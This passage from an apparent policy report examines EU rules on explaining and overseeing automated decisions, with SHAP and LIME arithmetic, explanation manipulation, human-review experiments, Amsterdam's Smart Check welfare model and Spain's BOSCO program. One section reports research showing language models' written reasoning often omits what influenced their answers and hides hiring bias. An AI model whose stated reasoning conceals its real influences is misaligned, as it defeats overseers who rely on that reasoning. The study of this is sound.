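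In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the GDPR in a bill separate from its amendments to the AI Act. The new Article 22 would state when companies may take automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for lenders to justify fully automated refusals, though they would still have to provide human intervention on request. Another part of the proposal would let companies reject access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender could try to use this against a rejected applicant who wants an explanation mainly to prepare a discrimination claim.

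## Tests of whether explanations and human review work

An explanation under Article 86 or the GDPR helps a rejected applicant only if it correctly describes what the system did. Human oversight under Article 14 protects her only if the overseer notices bad recommendations and overrules them. Researchers have tested whether these conditions hold, mostly on loan, income and hiring data.

A neural network or a model made of hundreds of decision trees needs a separate explanation method, unlike a points table. The most widely used method is SHAP, which applies a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs.

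### How SHAP divides the credit

Suppose a bank's model uses two inputs, income and address, and gives an applicant a 0.90 probability of approval. To measure what each input contributed, the software runs the model with and without it. The model needs a value for every input, so the software replaces the one it removes with the value of a comparison person, called the baseline. With both inputs replaced, the probability is 0.40. With only the applicant's real income it is 0.60, and with only her real address it is 0.50.

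The contribution of income depends on whether it is added before or after the address. Added first, income raises the probability by 0.20, from 0.40 to 0.60; added second, it raises the probability by 0.40, from 0.50 to 0.90. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.30. For the address, the two increases are 0.10 and 0.30, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.50, the total increase from 0.40 to 0.90.

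Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the general formula for a set *N* of inputs:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *S* runs through every group of inputs that leaves out input *i*, and *v(S)* is the output when only the inputs in *S* keep their real values. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, both fractions are one half. Twelve inputs give 4,096 combinations to run, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

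If the applicant's income fell to that of the comparison person, her probability would drop by 0.40, which is more than income's Shapley value of 0.30. In this model, a good income raises the probability more at a good address, and the Shapley value splits that extra increase equally between the two inputs.

The credit also changes with the baseline, even if the model and the applicant stay the same:

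| Comparison person | Starting probability | Credit for income | Credit for address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income, different address | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Same income as the applicant, different address | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Lower income, same address as the applicant | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. If the address stands in for ethnic origin, the bank will prefer the last row, where the address seems not to matter. In practice, SHAP software averages over a group of comparison people, often a sample of the training data. This makes the choice of baseline harder to notice, but somebody still has to make it, and neither the Act nor the Dun & Bradstreet judgment prescribes one.

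### When methods disagree about the same output

LIME, the best-known alternative to SHAP, creates thousands of altered copies of the applicant's data and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on data from the COMPAS reoffending tool, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed less on a program that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs gave the same word the same rank in fewer than one in ten cases. On photographs, however, SHAP and LIME agreed closely about which regions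 mattered.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen explanation methods conflict. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In 86% of the answers to a separate survey, respondents either chose between methods arbitrarily, such as by picking a favourite, or had no way of choosing.

A later paper, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), disputes what these figures prove. It argues that most of the methods compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". Disagreement indicates a fault only if the methods share a baseline and alter the inputs in the same way. The paper advises checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same inputs, and then comparing how each treats a missing input.

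For a developer, this largely answers the objection. The three rows in the loan example differ because each answers a different question, and a developer can ask all three. The rejected applicant can't, because the bank chooses the question and usually gives her only one answer.

A cautious bank could report only the factors on which several methods agree. *XALIGN* (2026) takes this approach with a dataset of German loans, where two versions of SHAP and LIME produced similar patterns for the loan's length, its amount and the state of the applicant's current account. The paper treats this agreement as evidence that the explanation is not a quirk of one technique, but not as proof that it is correct. The check is easy to run, but two versions of SHAP with the same badly chosen comparison group would also agree.

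*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) kept the explanation method, SHAP, the same and changed the model. Across 24 datasets, it made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same yes-or-no predictions. In 35.4% of them, the SHAP rankings of the inputs differed substantially, with a rank correlation below 0.5 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type. The large differences were between types, such as decision trees and linear models, because a linear model gives each input a fixed weight and so cannot give income more weight for people with a good address. In one example, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, but the largest factor is prior convictions in one explanation and age in the other.

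Thackshanaramana calls this a lottery, which seems too strong as a legal description, because two models can reach the same decision in different ways and an applicant has a right to know about the one that assessed her. The result matters more when a provider is choosing between two equally accurate models, because it can pick the one with the more presentable explanations.

### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

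*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), written while the Act was still a draft, makes the best-known case against using post-hoc explanation methods to satisfy the law. It distinguishes cooperative situations, such as engineers looking for errors in their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. Explanation methods can be useful in cooperative situations, but the paper argues that they are pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones.

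The argument starts from the legal purpose of explanations, which is to help people contest a decision or do better next time. An explanation has to be true to serve that purpose, but a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. Each explanation method summarises the model's mathematical shape differently. The company can therefore choose among many defensible explanations, and it has an interest in choosing the one that is hardest to attack. An outsider cannot show that the choice was wrong, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

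Bordt and colleagues support each step of their argument with small experiments. They applied four explanation methods to the same person and the same model. According to SHAP, the first input mattered a great deal, while according to another method the ninth mattered most. In the German loan data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations (statements of the form "you would have got the loan if...") for each person. They also trained one model to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another on randomly shuffled diagnoses. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart, so an explanation can look sensible even if the model has learned nothing.

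Finally, they argue that authorities must be able to run the model on their own cases even to check whether an explanation matches it. With that access, authorities can test directly whether the model treats women or migrants worse, and no longer need the company's explanation.

This is convincing for authorities, which will have such access under the Act, but less convincing as support for the claim that nobody can contest an explanation. Nobody can refute "income contributed 0.30" without knowing the baseline, but a court expert can check "with three years at your address you would have been accepted" by running the model once. The company can still choose which of many true statements to make, which is a real advantage, though a smaller one than being able to say anything.

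Hwang and colleagues later showed that explanations can be manipulated with little effort. They trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. Without changing the model, they replaced each person's age with the median of their age bracket, using twelve brackets, before computing the explanation. For one person, age's weight in the explanation fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from the most important factor to the fifth. Grouping ages is routine in data work and would not look suspicious in an audit.

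They also used software to find the age brackets that best hid the importance of age. The resulting explanations still matched the model's prediction for at least 88% of people. In a second dataset, on public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the apparent importance of race to nearly zero, and the explanations matched the model's prediction for 98% of people.

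A follow-up suggests that this rarely happens by accident. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used SHAP to explain a model's predictions for 120 people from an older US census dataset, with ages grouped in six ordinary ways. The credit SHAP gave to age changed by more than random variation in all six. Depending on the grouping, between 45% and 94% of people kept the same yes-or-no prediction but had a large change in that credit. But the order of the factors barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. A letter listing a bank's three main reasons would therefore usually have given the same reasons after the regrouping.

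Patel also proves that, for the version of SHAP tested, the regrouping produces exactly the explanation that the unchanged model would give for a person with the altered age, compared with a group whose ages have been altered in the same way. With three equally wide brackets, everyone under 41 counts as 29, so a 40-year-old who asks why she was refused would get an explanation that is accurate for a 29-year-old.

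LIME appeared less sensitive to the grouping, with changes beyond random variation in only two of the six cases. This is partly because LIME's results vary so much between runs. When Patel reran each method, LIME's results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's. An applicant who asked for an explanation twice could therefore get two different ones, even from an honest bank.

Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model. A market surveillance authority can do this because it has access to documentation and datasets, but an applicant who has only a letter from the bank cannot.

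### Explanation cards

In October 2026, Günther and colleagues, including two of the critics from 2022, Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg, proposed a remedy. A company would have to attach a card to each explanation, stating which conclusions the reader may and may not draw from it.

Their loan example uses a decision tree trained on German data from the time of the Deutschmark. The model rejects an applicant without savings, and the explanation is that she should open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. According to the card, any larger sum will also do, and her housing and other loans make no difference. But the advice holds only if she does not open a current account, and a new job or another dependant may change the result.

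Behind these sentences is a mathematical guarantee. The company has to find a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for every input, such that the model's score *f(x)* reaches the approval threshold *t* for every applicant *x* between them:

$$f(x) \ge t \quad \text{for all } l < x < u$$

The applicant can rely on the advice while other things in her life change if the limits on the card are far apart, but very narrow limits show that the advice is nearly worthless. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual without such a region around either the suggested change or the applicant's present situation gives no reliable information about how the model behaves.

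A second card is for a doctor who uses SHAP to understand a prediction of heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. A doctor might wrongly infer that the predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older, particularly if a chart shows higher SHAP values for older patients. In one example, the SHAP values for age rise with age while the patient's predicted risk falls, because the SHAP values of the other inputs change too. The card therefore adds a band to the chart showing the range of predictions for the 50 most similar patients when only their ages are changed. A wide band means that the doctor should not read the chart as a forecast.

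The cards would correct much of the misreading. They may also help when the explainer has a stake in the explanation, although Günther and colleagues present them mainly as a guide to interpretation. A sentence such as "any savings above 100 marks will do" makes a claim about the model that an authority can test. The cards also expose oddities in the model. For example, an applicant who learns that opening a current account would lose her the loan has something specific to object to.

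But the company would still choose the baseline, the method and which counterfactual to mention. The loan example is also easy, because a specialist can read a small decision tree anyway. Nobody has yet tested whether applicants or doctors understand the cards; Günther and colleagues leave that to future work. The card for doctors, with its bands and neighbourhoods, looks hard to understand even for a reader with scientific training.

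### What a language model's written reasoning reveals

SHAP and LIME work best on tables with a limited number of columns. A CV has hundreds of words, and Krishna and colleagues found some of the worst disagreement on text. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text reliably showed what produced the score, Tamsel could give it to recruiters.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and the Chinese model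 DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A model can copy a hint without writing out any steps, so its written reasoning may reveal more on problems that are too hard to solve without such steps.

A hiring experiment from the same year is closer to Tamsel's case. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had several leading models decide which applicants to interview. Once the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The models favoured women over men and Black over White applicants. A recruiter who read the models' written reasoning would have found no sign of this, only ordinary remarks about skills and experience.

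The direction of the bias varies between studies. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes an experiment in which three models favoured male names in all nine occupations. The bias grew by 22% when the CV contained only a name and a job title, which is a problem for applicants with little work experience. Tamsel therefore has to measure which group its tool disadvantages, because it cannot infer this from published results.

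Interpretability research instead examines the calculations inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered short prompts. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas before it produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of calculations to estimate the sum and another to determine the last digit. When it was asked how it had done this, its explanation was instead the school method of carrying the one.

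These traces are much better evidence than the model's own account, because the researchers could change a step and observe the effect. But the researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a CV with a job description is far longer than those prompts.

Partial access can still be useful. Karvonen and Marks located the internal patterns that correspond to race and sex in models they could download, and neutralised them while the model was running. The gap in interview rates usually fell below one percentage point. Tamsel could do this with an open-weight model without understanding the rest of the network, but it could not do it with a closed model.

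Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Do human reviewers correct the system or follow it?

If explanations are unreliable, more depends on the person who makes the final decision. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran one of the largest experiments on human oversight. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany.

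The applicants were real people who had earlier done two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received money from a lender and decided how much to pay back. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or to lend to. The better the chosen applicant had performed, the more the professional earned.

One group of professionals decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" system that did not use sex or nationality. A third group used a "generic" system that did use them and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The screen showed a grade for every characteristic, derived with LIME. With the generic system, a professional could see two pluses next to "male" and two minuses next to "female". The researchers also told the group using the generic system that relying on it could lead them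 to discriminate.

The professionals did not follow either system very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. This was enough to change who got chosen:

| | Men and women | Germans and Italians |
|---|---|---|
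| No AI | Choices favoured women | Choices favoured Germans |
| Fair system | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic system | Choices favoured men | Choices favoured Germans |

A reviewer can thus overrule a system often and still pass on its bias, because a small but consistent effect adds up over thousands of decisions. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups, so their biases and the system's reinforced each other when, for example, both favoured men.

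This is an unusually demanding test of transparency, since few real recruiters will see a tool's bias displayed so openly. It does not show whether the explanations helped, because no group received recommendations without them. Only a few euros were at stake, and most participants would have earned more by following either system than by using their own judgement. But a recruiter whose employer rewards quick and successful hiring has a similar incentive to follow a tool's recommendations.

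Interviews with 13 of the participants point to the same problem. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer rules on when to override a recommendation and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

An American experiment found a much stronger effect. Researchers at the University of Washington asked 528 people online to choose three of five candidates for an interview. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that four of the five were equally qualified, and that names and memberships signalled their race. The participants chose first without advice, then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, which the researchers had invented to control the amount of bias. Without advice or with neutral advice, they picked the racial groups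 at equal rates. With biased advice, they favoured the same group as the recommendations up to 90% of the time. TechRepublic's headline misreports this maximum as a general rate and the participants as recruiters.

The two results are compatible. In Washington the qualified candidates were equally good, so their CVs gave no reason to reject the recommendation. The European professionals chose between people with different incomes, education and interview scores, and had their own views about these differences. Recruiters at the supermarket chain will often be in the same position as the Washington participants, since applicants who score 71 and 73 are likely to look similar.

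HCAMag reports that bias fell by 13% in one variant, in which participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, so this remedy left most of the bias in place. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the European experiment, recommends having reviewers justify their overrides, giving them data on their own record, and monitoring the combined results of person and system. The experiment did not test these measures, but monitoring at least targets the combined results, which is where the problem appeared.

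It may be hard to prove in a legal dispute that an overseer trusted the AI system too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proof requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been, and that people disagree about what is fair in hiring. It concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove this bias.

That is probably right for a single rejection, but the European experiment offers another way to check an oversight arrangement as a whole. The researchers compared the choices of professionals who had the system with those of professionals who did not, so they did not need to know which applicant in each pair was the right choice. The supermarket chain could do the same by giving half its recruiters the CVs without scores for a month. If the recruiters with scores invite noticeably fewer women from the same pool of applicants, human oversight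 is not removing the tool's bias.

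## Welfare checks by public authorities: impact assessments, registers and source code

Before the city of Amsterdam let a program called Smart Check screen welfare applications, it compared the software's bias with that of its caseworkers. It also opened the software to outsiders. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the people involved, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the model and the figures.

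### A model that people can read

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant, and in some cases make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases, and save €2.4 million a year.

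The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution for each fact about the applicant (and sometimes for pairs of facts). In its simplest form, with 15 facts, the score is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15}))}}$$

Each *f* is a curve that the software learned from past cases and that anyone can print and read, so explaining a score doesn't require SHAP or LIME. In an invented example, *b* is −0.3, three registered addresses add 0.4, an earlier spell on welfare adds 0.3, and the applicant's savings subtract 0.1. The total is 0.3, which gives a score of 0.57. Smart Check flagged every score above 0.56, so the applicant would face an investigation. If the addresses had added nothing, the score would have been 0.48.

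The 15 facts included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age. It also avoided postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin.

The curves came from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that deciding which of these cases had been "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. More than half of the cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

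### Four ways to measure fairness

Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of fairness for the city's first model. They point in different directions:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
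| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted needless investigations to burden every group equally.

This choice does not give honest applicants in every group the same chance of being left alone. If *s* is the share of a group flagged wrongly, and *p* the share whose applications really need investigation, the risk for someone with a faultless application is:

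$$\text{risk} = \frac{s}{1 - p}$$

The table implies that *p*, the share of applications that needed investigating, was about 60% for non-Dutch and 47% for Dutch applicants in these data. If the city had brought *s*, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to 15% in both groups, it would still have flagged 37% of non-Dutch applicants with faultless applications and 28% of Dutch ones. The difference is smaller when few applications need investigating, as in ordinary use, but it disappears only if both groups need it equally often.

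When the groups differ in this way, an imperfect model cannot be equal on every measure, but a better model can still narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

### The correction and the pilot

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

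The city then reweighted the training data. This usually means giving some past cases more weight than others so that each group has the same share of problem cases. Suppose investigators had found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants. Each non-Western problem case would then count as 0.83 and each faultless one as 1.25, with the weights reversed for Western applicants. Both groups would have a weighted total of 50 problem cases, and the model would be less likely to rely on facts that stand in for nationality.

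The correction worked on the old applications. In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new ones, this time with real investigations, and the bias returned in the opposite direction:

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More wrong flags for Dutch applicants | More wrong flags for women |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely to get a wrong flag | Men 14% more likely |
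| Corrected model, old applications | Almost equal for Western and non-Western nationalities | Bias against men remained |
| Corrected model, pilot | More wrong flags for Dutch applicants | Women 22% more likely |

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56, which would have been easy to raise, was too low for ordinary applications because problem cases were so common in the training data. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain than the excess flags.

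Some of the gap may have been due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The results also depend on human investigators, who decided which flags were wrong. If they find fault more readily with migrants' applications, they will count fewer flags of migrants as mistakes, and the model's error rate for migrants will look lower than it is.

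Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not definitely rule out discrimination. His team wanted about another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which it had also found to be biased. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

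### What openness achieved in Amsterdam

Being able to read the model did not help the city foresee the result, because the curves show how much a third address adds to the score but not which groups have three addresses. Finding out whether a model burdens women more than men requires measuring the outcomes for each group.

Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, goes further and says that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's first test is a counterexample because it exposed a strong bias without harming any applicant, but the second test, on the corrected model, gave false reassurance.

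Openness did let other people check the city's work. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent it their own tests, and officials ran these on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to the newsroom's knowledge. The arrangement requires trust, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the journalists confirmed the early bias and found another that the city had not looked for. Parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged than people without children, and the correction for nationality had widened that gap.

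Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a correction for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected for a different reason. It called the experiment disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, 1,000 applications would include 30 fraudulent ones, and a model that wrongly flagged one in ten honest applicants would send 97 honest people to the investigators.

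### BOSCO: errors in secret rules

Spain's Ministry for the Ecological Transition uses a program called BOSCO to check who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The program checks official data about the applicant against conditions set by law. It was opaque because the ministry kept the code secret. Any competent programmer could understand the code if the ministry released it.

In 2019 Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, revealed that BOSCO was refusing the discount to people who were entitled to it, as its *Towards transparency of automated decisions* recounts. The known errors affected some widowed pensioners and large families. FSFE (2026), an article by the Free Software Foundation Europe, describes one woman whose application BOSCO automatically and wrongly discarded.

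Civio had asked the ministry for the program's specifications, test results and source code, and received no answer. Spain's transparency authority, the Council of Transparency and Good Governance, upheld only part of its complaint. In *Source code of the telematic application of the social bond*, the Council explains that it regarded the code as protected intellectual property. Civio obtained a functional description and test cases, but not the code.

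In court, the state also cited security as a reason to keep the code secret. A government report claimed that anyone who knew the code could attack the ministry's systems, use them to mine cryptocurrency, or even reach data held by the tax agency. The National Court accepted this report in 2024, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024). This is a weak argument for keeping a benefits calculator secret permanently, because if reading the program is enough to break into the tax agency, the ministry has a security problem that secrecy hides but does not fix.

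The Supreme Court overturned the refusal on 11 September 2025 and ordered the state to provide the code, after weighing the public's right to information against the limits in Spain's transparency law (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). Civio (2025) reports that the judges separated the program's rules from the personal data it processes, so privacy was no reason to withhold the rules. They also cited Radar Covid, Spain's contact-tracing app, as an example of how publishing code can help people find and correct faults.

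Civio reads the judgment as covering every public algorithm. The principle does apply to all of them, but a court that weighs interests can reach a different result in another case. An agency that detects fraud could argue that publishing its rules would tell fraudsters what to avoid. That argument hardly applies to BOSCO, because the conditions for the discount are already public law.

*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) goes further, arguing that the state should have to publish its algorithms as it publishes regulations, because both determine decisions in advance. This is persuasive for BOSCO, where an error in the code changes who gets the discount just as an amendment to the law would, but less so for a neural network, which contains no rule that citizens could read.

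Civio won, but it still did not have the source code at the end of 2025. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, Civio is preparing requests for other programs, including some that the social security and public employment services use.

### Is a program of fixed rules an AI system?

Smart Check would clearly fall under the AI Act because its curves came from past cases. BOSCO probably would not, because the Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, covers only systems that infer, and Recital 12 excludes those that only execute rules defined solely by people.

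A lawyer for a rejected applicant could reply that the same recital counts systems that reason from encoded knowledge as AI. But such expert systems combine many rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down case by case, whereas BOSCO, as far as its function is known, compares facts with conditions. The distinction is not sharp, and a large benefits program with hundreds of interacting rules might fall on either side.

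The result is hard to justify to an applicant, who loses the same discount whether a programmer or a training run caused the wrong refusal. Before Smart Check, Amsterdam used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and sex as risk factors. If officials set its points by hand, the Act would not cover the scorecard but would cover its carefully tested successor, even though the scorecard was cruder and more openly discriminatory.

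Limiting which software the Act covers makes sense, because otherwise it would apply to every spreadsheet in a welfare office. People can also check fixed rules against the law in a way they cannot check a large neural network, provided they can see the rules. In Spain, getting access to the rules took seven years and relied on a freedom of information law.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

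A system that public authorities use to judge whether people are entitled to essential benefits is high-risk under Annex III, point 5(a). Amsterdam could not have relied on the exemption in Article 6(3) by arguing that Smart Check only prepared the work of investigators, because the system evaluated people's personal circumstances, which is profiling. The city developed the system for its own use, so it would have been both provider and deployer.

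As a public deployer, it would have had to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before first using the system. The same duty applies to private companies that provide public services and to deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, which the AI Office had prepared with input from the EU's fundamental rights agency. The Commission is inviting comments until 15 January 2027 and is looking for deployers to test the draft on their own systems (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

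The draft follows the six elements of Article 27(1). The answers below are what Amsterdam might have written just before its pilot:

| Element | Possible answer | Would it have exposed the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The process in which the deployer will use the system | Smart Check makes the first selection, and an enforcement officer checks each flag | No |
| (b) Period and frequency of use | Every new application for about three months | No |
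| (c) Groups likely to be affected | All applicants, particularly migrants, women and parents | Partly: listing parents might have prompted the missing test |
| (d) Specific risks of harm to them | Needless investigations and late payments; tests show almost equal treatment by nationality | No, because the old applications gave a misleading result |
| (e) Human oversight | One employee checks the flag, another investigates, a third decides on the benefit | No: this protects against wrong refusals more than needless investigations |
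| (f) Measures if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | Stop the pilot if wrong flags fall more heavily on one group | No, but it would have committed the city to stopping |

Amsterdam had completed a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI assessment, and had trained staff not to trust the model too much. The new questionnaire would probably have added little, since the decisive evidence appeared only when the city ran the system on new applicants.

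Other authorities have more to learn from the impact assessment. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its fraud model singled out vulnerable groups, and France's family benefits agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. An official who completes element (d) for such a system must at least record that nobody has checked it for bias.

The duty has weak points. The deployer sends the questionnaire to the market surveillance authority but does not need its approval, and has to update the answers only if it considers them out of date. It can also rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the provider's, under a rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. Smart Check's bias reversed between two groups of applicants in the same city, so a second city that borrowed Amsterdam's assessment would have had little reason to trust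 it. As amended, *Article 27* also allows deployers to reuse parts of their data protection assessment, which saves work but could encourage copying.

In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer federation CECU criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards and calls for affected people to take part. Participation improved Amsterdam's Smart Check, since benefit recipients' objections led the city to drop some variables, including age. But it did not give them a say over whether the pilot went ahead. The elected city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

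### What the EU database will contain

Article 49 requires registration before use, and Article 71 makes most of the registration database public. The provider describes the system's purpose, the data it uses and, briefly, its logic. Annex VIII also requires the instructions for use, so any accuracy figures in them should become public. A public authority registers its own use and adds a summary of its impact assessment. A private bank must do the assessment for a credit-scoring system but does not have to register its use, so the public does not see a summary.

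| System | Who registers it | Who can read the entry |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system for public benefits | Provider and public deployer | Everyone |
| High-risk system for law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control | Provider and public deployer, with fewer details | The Commission and certain national authorities |
| Annex III system that its provider declares not high-risk | Provider, in a shorter entry | Everyone, except in the areas above |
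| Program of fixed rules that is not an AI system | Nobody | There is no entry |

The non-public part covers some of the people least able to defend themselves. The foreword to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' report on high-risk AI (FRA, 2025) names decisions on both public benefits and asylum as sensitive. Yet asylum seekers, unlike welfare applicants, will not be able to look up the system that assesses them. Police have good reasons to hide how they detect crime, but those reasons do not justify keeping every system's existence and error rates secret.

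If Amsterdam had declared Smart Check a merely preparatory tool, the shorter entry in the third row, which the 2026 amendments preserved, would have made that claim public. De Zwart or a journalist could then have replied that profiling rules out the exemption. Nobody can challenge BOSCO in this way, because a ministry must publicly disclose its conclusion that a program is not high-risk, but not its conclusion that a program is not AI.

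The Dutch national Algorithm Register, a precursor of the database, gives an idea of how informative entries may be. The city submitted Smart Check to it in spring 2023. The entry, titled *Researchworthiness* in the automatic English translation, lists the data sources, the assessments and the steps of human review. This is more than most applicants anywhere could find out about such a system. But the entry still presents the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases. The page was changed in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot had failed, and is marked "out of use", but it doesn't mention the pilot's results.

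The EU database could repeat this problem, although the Act requires providers and public deployers to keep their entries up to date. Article 72 also requires providers to collect data on how their systems perform in use. Such data are closer to the evidence that exposed Smart Check's problems than any description written in advance, but someone still has to compare them with the public entry. FRA urges governments to give oversight authorities enough money, staff and technical support.

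A register entry for BOSCO would probably have been accurate, but it would not have helped anyone find the program's errors. The ministry would have described the legal conditions for the discount, because it believed the program followed them. The errors lay where the code differed from those conditions, so finding them requires reading the code or running test cases with known answers. The Act lets authorities do this under the conditions described earlier, but gives the public no right to source code.

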